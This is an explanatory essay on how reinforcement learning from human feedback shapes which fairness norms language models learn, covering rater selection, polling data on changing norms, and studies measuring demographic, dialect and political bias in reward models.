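# Human feedback, changing norms of fairness, and whose norms language models learn

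## Human feedback training and norms of fairness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers, a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Some of the comparisons involve how people should be treated, such as whether a joke about immigrants is acceptable or what a divorced couple owe each other. People's choices in these comparisons reflect norms of fairness, a group's shared expectations about how people should be treated relative to one another. These norms change, and whether a trained model changes with them depends first on how the training works.

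### The training steps

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a pretrained model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then produces jumbled web text about governors, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that has been through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops. The pretrained model already contains many different norms of fairness, because predicting the next line of a sermon takes different norms from predicting the next line of a union pamphlet.

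The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer keeps the same prediction task but uses only prompts paired with good replies. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method other developers followed.

The developer then collects preference comparisons. A rater reads a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is better. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, but training used only which answer won. Lambert points out that the winner only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong. Both may also be unfair.

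From these records the developer trains a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for any answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r stands for an answer's score:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose a prompt asks whether an employer may pay part-time staff a lower hourly rate for the same work. Answer A says no and scores 1.5; answer B says yes and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A in 73 of 100 comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

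The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart, so no particular score means "fair". A higher score means that raters would probably prefer that answer, for whatever mixture of fairness, accuracy, tone and length influenced them.

In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely, this goes wrong. The reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement, and hard optimisation against it can end in repeated text or outright nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training:

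maximise: average score − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It grows quickly when the new model favours answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. β sets the strength of the penalty.

This problem has an exact solution. The best model under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference model in the part-time workers example gave answer A 20% of the time and B 80%, then with β at 1, A rises to about 40%, which leaves it in the minority even though raters prefer it. With β at 0.25, it rises to 93%. Developers use the penalty to keep the model coherent, but it also preserves the reference model's norms.

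Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut from 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each winning answer against the losing one, relative to the reference model. Leading developers now run many rounds of training that combine preference training with other kinds, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

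### What "fair" refers to

"Fairness" has at least three meanings in this field. The first is how a model treats people of different groups, such as whether it writes equally warm reference letters for two applicants whose names suggest different ethnic backgrounds. The second is which views of fairness appear in the model's answers when a user asks, for example, whether inheritance tax is just. The third is whether the training procedure gave the raters' own views fair weight, which depends on how their many judgements were combined into one score.

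A model can endorse equal treatment in every answer and still write colder letters for people with certain names. It can also write faultless letters after a training process that overruled the same minority of raters every time. Evidence about a model's stated norms, its behavior, or the fairness of its training is weak evidence about the other two, and much confusion comes from citing studies of one in arguments about another.

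What people do, what they approve of and what is right are different matters. Many people who think housework should be shared equally do not share it equally, and neither fact settles what a fair division would be. A rater's click in a preference comparison is something a person does, generally for pay and under instructions. The developer reads it as a sign of what people approve of, and a user who asks the finished model for advice may take the answer as a guide to what is right. Lambert connects this last step with Hume's guillotine, the principle that no "ought" follows from an "is", and adds that choosing something is not the same as judging it better. A norm of fairness, as the term is used here, concerns what people approve of and expect, which polls measure directly, if imperfectly.

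### A norm that moved

Few norms have been tracked for as long as the American one on same-sex marriage. Since 1996 the polling company Gallup has asked US adults whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages. Since 2001 it has also asked, as a separate question, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The figures below come from the full record that Gallup (2026) published with its latest poll. For years with several polls, they are from May.

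| Year | Marriages should be valid | Relations morally acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | not asked |
| 2004 | 42% | 42% |
| 2009 | 40% | 49% |
| 2012 | 50% | 54% |
| 2015 | 60% | 63% |
| 2019 | 63% | 63% |
| 2022 | 71% | 71% |
| 2023 | 71% | 64% |
| 2024 | 69% | 64% |
| 2025 | 68% | 64% |
| 2026 | 65% | 62% |

Support for legal recognition rose unevenly, by 13 points in the 13 years to 2009 and by 31 points in the next 13 years. It dropped from 46% in 2007 to 40% in 2008, and it has fallen every year since 2023.

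Poll results can also vary for reasons other than a change in opinion. Until 2005, Gallup's interviewers asked about "marriages between homosexuals". When Gallup tested the old and new wordings on separate half-samples in May 2006, support was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new one. Question order seems to matter too, because support tended to be lower in polls that did not first ask other questions about gay rights. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points. If the earlier polls had similar margins, chance could explain each yearly change since 2023, and the total fall of six points is only just larger than chance would explain.

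The fall is more convincing because it happened mostly among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that their support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats was 87% in both years. A year earlier, Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reported that the parties were moving in opposite directions even though the national figure looked steady.

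The two columns also diverged between 2022 and 2023, when moral acceptance fell by seven points while support for legal recognition did not change. Views on a closely related norm followed a different trend throughout. The share of Americans who find changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021, when Gallup first asked, to 38% now. So "the norm has changed" is usually too coarse a statement to train a model on, and somebody has to specify which norm changed and among whom.

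### What tracking requires

A model tracks a norm if, when the norm changes, the model's behaviour changes in the same direction without a long delay. For a model trained on human feedback to do this, raters' judgements must reflect the new norm, those judgements must be used in training, and training must change the model's behaviour.

Raters may well hold the new norm without expressing it in their ratings. Most of them work from detailed written instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions, the data reflect the norm that held when the instructions were written. Raters also choose only between the answers they are shown, so they cannot express the new norm when both answers assume the old one.

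Getting human judgements into training is largely a matter of money and timing. Comparisons seem to work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, so developers cannot rely only on old ones. According to Lambert, a smallish contract for human comparisons costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. A single human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one made by another language model costs less than a cent. Developers still prize human data, but how much they use of each kind is not public. The mix matters for tracking changing norms because a judging model learned its own norms from earlier text and raters, so a comparison it made last week could easily reflect the norms of several years ago.

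The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of how much opinion has to change before a model's behaviour does. If raters chose between an answer supporting legal recognition of same-sex marriage and one opposing it in the same proportions as Gallup's respondents, leaving out those with no opinion, the best-fitting score gap in favour of recognition would have been −0.92 in 1996 and +0.93 in 2022. Preference training would therefore have pushed the model in opposite directions in those two years. For 2026 the gap is +0.71, so training would favour the same answer as in 2022 by a somewhat smaller margin, and a user might never notice. Real raters are not a national sample and real prompts are seldom this blunt, but a shift in opinion that crosses 50% probably changes the model's behaviour far more visibly than one that does not. Even when opinion does cross 50%, the penalty for moving away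 from the reference model works against the change.

The optimistic view is that developers can manage changing norms because training on human feedback has no particular norm built into it. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes an influential 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who described learning from a reward model as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the legal or social framework, provided that developers can supply enough feedback. Leike and colleagues were not writing about change over time, but their point extends naturally to it. When a norm changes, developers can collect new comparisons and train again, without having to find and rewrite a rule. Chatbots also give them a running supply of reactions from ordinary users, through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side choices, which the first experiments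 lacked. The optimistic view seems right about what the method permits.

The objection is that feedback records only some people's views at one time. Lambert and colleagues trace part of the problem to the origins of reinforcement learning in control engineering, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Human preferences change, but a reward model trained on last year's comparisons keeps giving the same scores until someone replaces it. If people take some of their norms from the models they consult, outdated feedback might also slow changes in society's norms, a concern called value lock-in.

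Collecting new feedback keeps the data current, but it doesn't address the objection that the data reflect only some people's norms. Lambert and colleagues ask whose values a model encodes when its reward model is trained on the pooled choices of crowdworkers. The poll shows why the choice of raters matters. In May 2026, 78% of Americans under 35 supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. Feedback from a disproportionately young pool of raters would be up to date but still well away from the national figure. The gap between Democrats and Republicans that month was 50 points, which is more than national support changed in the 26 years from 1996 to 2022.

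## Who the raters are and what they are asked

Developers almost never recruit raters for preference comparisons at random from the public. They find applicants through a contractor or an online marketplace, test them, and pay the successful ones to follow written instructions. At each step some people drop out or set their own opinions aside, so a good deal of selection among norms of fairness happens before training starts.

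### The documented case: InstructGPT

OpenAI described these steps in unusual detail for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a supplier of data labour. In a screening test, applicants flagged prompts and answers that might upset people, ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers scored these replies out of seven. Applicants also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

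OpenAI's researchers scored applicants on the flagging and ranking tasks by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. An applicant lost points for judging a political joke harmless if the researchers had marked it as sensitive. The researchers wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different groups, and they may well have found them, but the test also favoured people whose sense of what is offensive resembled the researchers' own. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreement with experts is a usual criterion for deciding which raters to keep.

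The company asked the question about cultural groups instead of choosing raters by background, which it said it could not legally do. The raters' backgrounds are known only from a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and there were about as many men as women. About four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a study of developers' published alignment documents, adds that 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Southeast Asian was the ethnicity given by 53%, but the study reports this figure as the share of raters located in Southeast Asia.

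Once hired, raters worked from instructions that the researchers revised during the project, and they could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. The instructions for the final evaluations called for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Harmlessness included treating people with kindness and respect and not using biased language against a particular group. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. This test is also quite a specific norm, since good customer assistants tend to avoid taking sides.

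The order of priorities mattered at least as much as the definitions. Raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about immigrants, and a rater has to choose between a funny joke and a polite refusal. The rater should probably prefer the joke under the training instructions and the refusal under the evaluation instructions, so the same person would produce opposite preference comparisons without any change in their views about immigrants.

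Even with the screening and the instructions, two raters agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. If all comparisons were equally contested, each rater would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73). To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so on that assumption around one record in six held the minority's answer, and nothing marked which ones. A second set of raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often, at 77%. So the screening did not obviously make the team more uniform overall, though it could have done so on sensitive topics, which were a small part of the work.

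Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", and they did not claim that this group was the right one. It included the raters, the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases, and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data. The researchers also noted that the customer waitlist had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted it towards the company's own networks.

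OpenAI also checked whether the reward model had learned only the particular preferences of its own raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, against 72.4% for the groups in training. The small drop is somewhat reassuring, but all five groups had passed the same test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would predict the preferences of people whom OpenAI would have turned down.

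### What developers disclose now

*Decoding Alignment* found no comparable information about raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work. The wider industry is not much more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Three of the points cover where new human-made data came from, what instructions the people who made it received, and how the company paid, located and protected them. These three belong to a group of twelve points on how companies acquire data, of which the average company earned 31%. IBM earned all twelve, AI21 Labs eleven and Writer seven. Google and Meta earned four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

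The group also covers web crawling, licensed text and machine-made data, so Anthropic's three points could be for something other than raters. OpenAI scored only one point, so it met at most one of the three criteria on human data. These scores are for models current in May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, and they measure what companies publish rather than how they treat people. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall is probably due to stricter questions, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the points, but they also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

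Pay is especially poorly documented. Ouyang and colleagues gave no rates. The 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive, but the survey came from the people who had hired them. Pay also affects who the raters are. An hourly rate that few people in London would accept may be a good wage in Manila or Dhaka, which probably partly explains the respondents' nationalities.

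Outsiders can't tell how far experts and AI graders have replaced general raters, though AI comparisons are far cheaper than human ones. Newer companies such as Turing and Mercor now supply human data, and Meta has bought a stake in Scale AI. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, several companies said that they used no human labour to create training data. Human raters' norms may still reach those companies' models through other models' answers. A tax lawyer can explain what an inheritance tax does but has no special authority on whether it is fair, and hiring more such specialists would also narrow the pool of raters, making it even more educated than OpenAI's was.

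### How much judgements differ

Some of the clearest measurements come from research on offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 short posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as a stated preference for avoiding Black doctors. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

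Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Black participants rated the five posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. Scores on a scale measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities had a correlation of −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness and −0.57 with ratings of racism. These scores account for about a third of the variation between participants in ratings of racism, while race accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings of offensiveness.

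In their second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post, as in an ordinary labelling job. The associations were in the same direction as in the first study, though some were only marginally significant. Across the two studies, more conservative raters were also more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Replacing one set of raters with another would therefore change both which prejudice and whose everyday speech gets flagged. These differences can carry over into software. Sap and colleagues found that scores from Perspective API, a popular automatic toxicity detector, matched the ratings of anti-Black posts by people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale more closely than the ratings by people who scored low.

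Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), at Google and two British universities, ran a similar exercise on chatbot safety in *DICES Dataset*. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Labelling jobs usually have three to five raters per item. The 16 questions covered harm, misinformation, politics and unfair bias, which the researchers defined as inciting hatred against an individual or group.

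The raters disagreed a great deal, but it is less clear which groups differ. On a standard measure of reliability, Latino raters agreed with one another most. On two others, which track how strongly a group's answers cluster on one option, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Aroyo and colleagues give no single figure for how much the groups differ.

They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their counts before and after show that this removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino ones. The numbers are small, and the people dropped may all have been careless. But a rater who sincerely thinks all 350 conversations are fine looks the same as a careless one, so a routine quality check can remove people who hold that view.

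To collect a broad range of feedback for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. In the resulting 8,011 conversations, participants scored answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what made an answer good. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, using samples meant to match the census in Britain and the United States. They recruited separately in 33 other countries because Europeans and North Americans would otherwise have taken most of the places. The sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

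Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities in a model mattered to them, out of 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Participants disagreed more about how much it mattered that a model shared their values. Those ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and were roughly bell-shaped, so about two-thirds fell between 28 and 80. The slider scores are harder to interpret because participants chose their own topics, so a difference between two groups' scores may partly reflect what they asked about.

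In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta avoided that difficulty by showing everyone the same answers. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people as nationally representative samples of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers had prepared the other three so that two leaned towards opposite values and one was balanced. They analysed two contrasts that account for much of the variation in values worldwide: traditional against secular values, and an emphasis on security against an emphasis on self-expression. Neither contrast is itself a norm of fairness, but both are relevant to many such norms.

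In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. A person's country is therefore a rather poor guide to which answers they will prefer. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, a range that included only 41% of the participants' scores. The 41% is approximate because GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it had been right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose leanings the researchers already knew.

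This uniformity limits what raters can express. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. For most prompts, a rater with traditional preferences had no matching answer to choose. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. They also found that standard training methods largely failed to learn these preferences from PRISM's answers, so recruiting people from 75 countries does not help much if the answers they choose between all lean the same way.

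These studies are evidence against the common remedy of matching raters to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Sap and colleagues' participants were 59% liberal and 29% conservative. Correcting their ethnic proportions could easily leave that imbalance in place, although political leaning predicted their ratings of racism far better than race did. Even politics is an unreliable guide to someone's view of a particular norm. More than a third of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in Gallup's latest poll, so a Republican hired to represent the opposing view might well not hold it. Demographic balance still has some value, because groups do differ and some experiences are rare outside particular groups. But a developer that wants a range of views would do better to measure views, for example with a short questionnaire, although hiring based on the answers could raise legal problems.

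### How seldom fairness comes up

Differences between raters can affect a model's norms only if the comparisons concern those norms, and few do. In the InstructGPT data, raters marked about 1% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgement. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined in more detail a preference dataset that Anthropic had released and many others had used for training. Five researchers drew up a list of human values from the philosophical literature and assigned one value to each of 6,501 examples. Their agreement score on a trial batch of 200 was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

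| Main value in the example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

Two-thirds of the examples are about finding information, such as where to get a flu vaccination. The justice category includes privacy and cruelty to dogs, so questions about how people should be treated relative to one another are even rarer, although some of them probably fall under civility and tolerance.

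Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over three whole datasets. It assigned 1.76% of Anthropic's data, or roughly 3,000 comparisons, to the category of justice and rights. The share was 0.17% in a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and 0.04% in an OpenAI dataset of answers to factual questions, or about eight of 19,578 examples.

In Anthropic's data the share was the same, 1.76%, among the answers that raters chose and the answers they rejected. The label describes what a conversation is about, and the two answers in a comparison belong to the same conversation, so the equal shares don't show that raters were indifferent to justice. The classifier was also given only about the first hundred words of each example, which the two versions would often have in common. The audit therefore measures how often fairness comes up, not which view of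 it raters prefer. Some of the chosen answers were poor, including one that responded to a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women by proposing to rename them "Wombo".

Rarity matters because developers fit a reward model to the whole dataset, so a topic that makes up 2% of the comparisons has about 2% of the influence. A small sample can also misrepresent what raters think. If raters as a group favour equal hourly pay for part-time and full-time staff by 60 to 40, and ten comparisons address the question, each judged by one person, the chance that equal pay fails to win a majority of the ten is about 37%. With a thousand such comparisons, the chance would be negligible. A reward model trained on so few comparisons about fairness has to score answers on the topic using what it learned from other comparisons, such as a preference for a polite tone, and what the pretrained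 model already contained.

A model can still learn a lot from a few examples. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French although at least 96% of its data was in English, and a model might extend a general habit of respectful treatment to cases no rater considered. Obi and colleagues accept that an uneven spread of topics need not make a model worse, and give more weight to the lack of variety among the rare examples. A habit of respect may be enough for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to buy a slave, but it gives much less guidance on inheritance tax or the division of housework, where respectful people disagree.

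### Whether the norms are really the developer's

The norms in the data are largely the developer's, because developers pay raters to apply guidelines rather than their own views. OpenAI chose raters partly because they agreed with its researchers, and the order of priorities in its instructions could reverse a rater's choice. Some instructions also seem to have affected how the finished model answers questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

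In the DICES study, Google's in-house safety experts, who define the guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations as the raters and disagreed with the majority of them in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% the reverse. Individual mistakes would mostly cancel out in a majority of about a hundred people, so this looks like a real difference in standards. But the study set out to collect diverse opinions, and a commercial team trained thoroughly in the guidelines would probably agree with the experts more often.

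Guidelines also can't settle every case, and they seem likely to leave raters without an answer early on when the question is fairness. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) lists several incompatible conceptions of fairness. One, from John Rawls, favours whatever leaves the worst-off people best off. Another, from Aristotle, requires treating like cases alike. If a bonus had to be divided among staff who did the same work, a follower of Rawls might give more to the lowest paid, while a follower of Aristotle would give everyone the same. A rater told to prefer the fairer answer has to choose between these conceptions. OpenAI acknowledged that raters would face such choices when it told them to use their best judgement on difficult trade-offs.

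So the reply is probably right where a guideline is specific, and wrong where it is vague or missing. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rating work falls into each category, and Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect the data. The division matters when norms change. A developer can rewrite a guideline in an afternoon and have raters apply the new norm in the next batch of comparisons. But the more closely raters follow their instructions, the more keeping up with changing norms depends on someone at the company noticing the changes.

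## Whose opinions reward models score highly

Raters' opinions and a developer's guidelines affect a trained model through what the reward model learns from them. Researchers can examine this directly, even if they know nothing about the raters, because a reward model scores any answer to any prompt. They have examined several dozen reward models that companies and academics have released. The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not public, so the evidence comes from smaller and mostly older systems.

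### Testing with paired answers

Researchers usually test a reward model by comparing its scores for two answers that differ in one respect, such as dialect, over hundreds of pairs. Raw scores are hard to compare across models because each model has its own scale, so researchers usually count how often one version scores higher. In some ways this is easier than testing a chatbot, which may refuse to answer a political question.

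In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a Reddit forum for legal advice, using upvotes in place of raters' choices. They then put "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. The model scored the "woman" version above the "man" version in 90% of pairs, and above the version with neither sentence in 99%. Without either sentence, the model scored the answer with more votes higher in 79% of pairs. That figure fell to 61% when the researchers added "I am a woman." only to the answer with fewer votes.

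Other tests keep the answer the same and change the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) took requests for which the user's race or sex should not matter, such as one for cooking instructions. They wrote versions mentioning a man or a woman, or a white or a Black person, and scored identical answers under both versions with a recent model from Skywork, a popular series of open reward models. The male version produced the higher score in 73.8% of cases and the white version in 69.0%.

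Most of this gap would have no effect on training. Demir and colleagues trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each for scoring above the group's average. If every answer to the male version scores 0.24 higher, the average also rises by 0.24 and the difference cancels out.

The part that does not cancel out comes from differences between answers. Answers the language model wrote for the male version of a prompt scored 0.379 higher under that version than under the female one. Answers it wrote for the female version also scored higher under the male version, but by only 0.088. Apart from the general male advantage, an answer scored about 0.15 higher when the prompt matched the version it was written for. The scores therefore reward the language model for answering men and women differently.

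### Opinions on survey questions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the American public, using 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each model scored every possible answer separately, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options. Elle then measured how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

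The closeness of the match depended mainly on the model. In a similar comparison with participants in the PRISM study, the best model scored 0.93 and the worst 0.73. But the seven models tended to match the same groups better, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups. The correlation reached 0.91 for income groups but was only 0.05 for citizenship. The closest matches were with people from the American South who had little formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

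Southerners with little schooling would be a surprising group for these models to represent, given who usually does the rating, but the method may partly explain the result. If a model gives four options nearly equal scores, the method converts them to about 25% each, which is closest to the answers of whichever group is most divided. People at each political extreme probably agree with one another more, so any such model would seem to represent them poorly. The percentages also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score makes the percentages more lopsided, but a developer who also doubled the penalty β would still be training towards the same language model.

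Two of the reward models in Elle's study, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, favored left-leaning statements in a different test. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matched topics. All three open reward models they tested, including these two, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was strong on climate change, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored slightly higher. So a reward model can lean left when it scores political statements and still be closest to the opinions of a fairly conservative part of the country on survey questions.

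Elle also tested whether prompts could steer the scores towards a particular group's opinions, which might let a developer use one reward model to represent many groups. Elle tried adding a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey-style question with the group's name as the answer. The effects were small, and most models matched a group's opinions better without the added text. Kumar and colleagues found that mentioning someone's identity can change scores a lot, but a change caused by the word "woman" does not bring the scores any closer to what women think. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may be easier to steer.

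### Dialect

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 reward models scored text in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the paper's term for the variety usually treated as standard. The researchers took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, the standard benchmark for reward models, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the examples in African American Language, applying rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

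Every model picked the better answer less often in the rewritten examples. The average drop was four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model scored a refusal higher for the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer containing a PIN higher for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of an answer, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. They did so even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training a chatbot on these scores would push it to answer those prompts in mainstream English.

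The result is less clear for text that people wrote. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of original texts, mostly tweets, and human translations into mainstream English. Nine of the 17 models gave the African American Language version significantly higher scores, six gave the mainstream version higher scores, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts, so they are unusual inputs for a reward model. But the rewriting software produces somewhat unnatural text. In an earlier test of its pronunciation rules, judges rated the results about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the large gap could be a penalty for odd writing. Unnatural text could also explain part of the drop in accuracy, but that drop seems more worrying because a user who writes in a dialect should still get the better answer.

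It is also uncertain what a fair score would be. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Even if a reward model scored both versions equally, it would still be unclear which one these users want.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

Elle found no common pattern of stereotyping across the seven models, although UltraRM consistently gave stereotypical sentences the highest scores. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) did find a common pattern in more capable models. They tested 27 models, including some language models trained directly on comparisons, and examined five highly ranked reward models in detail.

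One of their tests used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with alternative continuations. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, one continuation calls him a probable terrorist, another a pacifist, and a third is an irrelevant sentence about a dog. Ghazaryan and Dönmez counted how often the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher than the stereotypical one, and report the result as log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Zero means an even split, and a negative number means the stereotypical continuation scored higher more often.

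Four of the five models were fairly close to zero overall, but opposite biases in different categories can cancel out in an overall score. In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores 50 pairs about gender and 50 about religion. The anti-stereotypical answer wins 20 of the gender pairs and 30 of the religion pairs, so it wins 50 out of 100 and the log-odds are zero, the same as for a model that split both categories evenly. Yet this model is ten percentage points away from an even split in each category, and its preference for anti-stereotypical answers about religion doesn't help a woman asking for career advice.

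The overall figure also depends on how many of the test's pairs cover each topic. If the same invented model scored 20 pairs about gender and 80 about religion, it would prefer the anti-stereotypical answer in 8 of the gender pairs and 48 of the religion pairs, or 56 out of 100. The model would then appear to avoid stereotypes, even though the way it scores answers had not changed.

The results were much the same for Skywork-8B, an older model than the one Demir and colleagues tested. The percentages here are calculated from the log-odds that Ghazaryan and Dönmez report.

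| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotypical answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The religion figure could be due to chance because it rests on only 78 pairs. The gender result is more secure because it recurs in other models. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the larger pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the opposite. Seven models favoured the racial stereotype and seven favoured the anti-stereotype.

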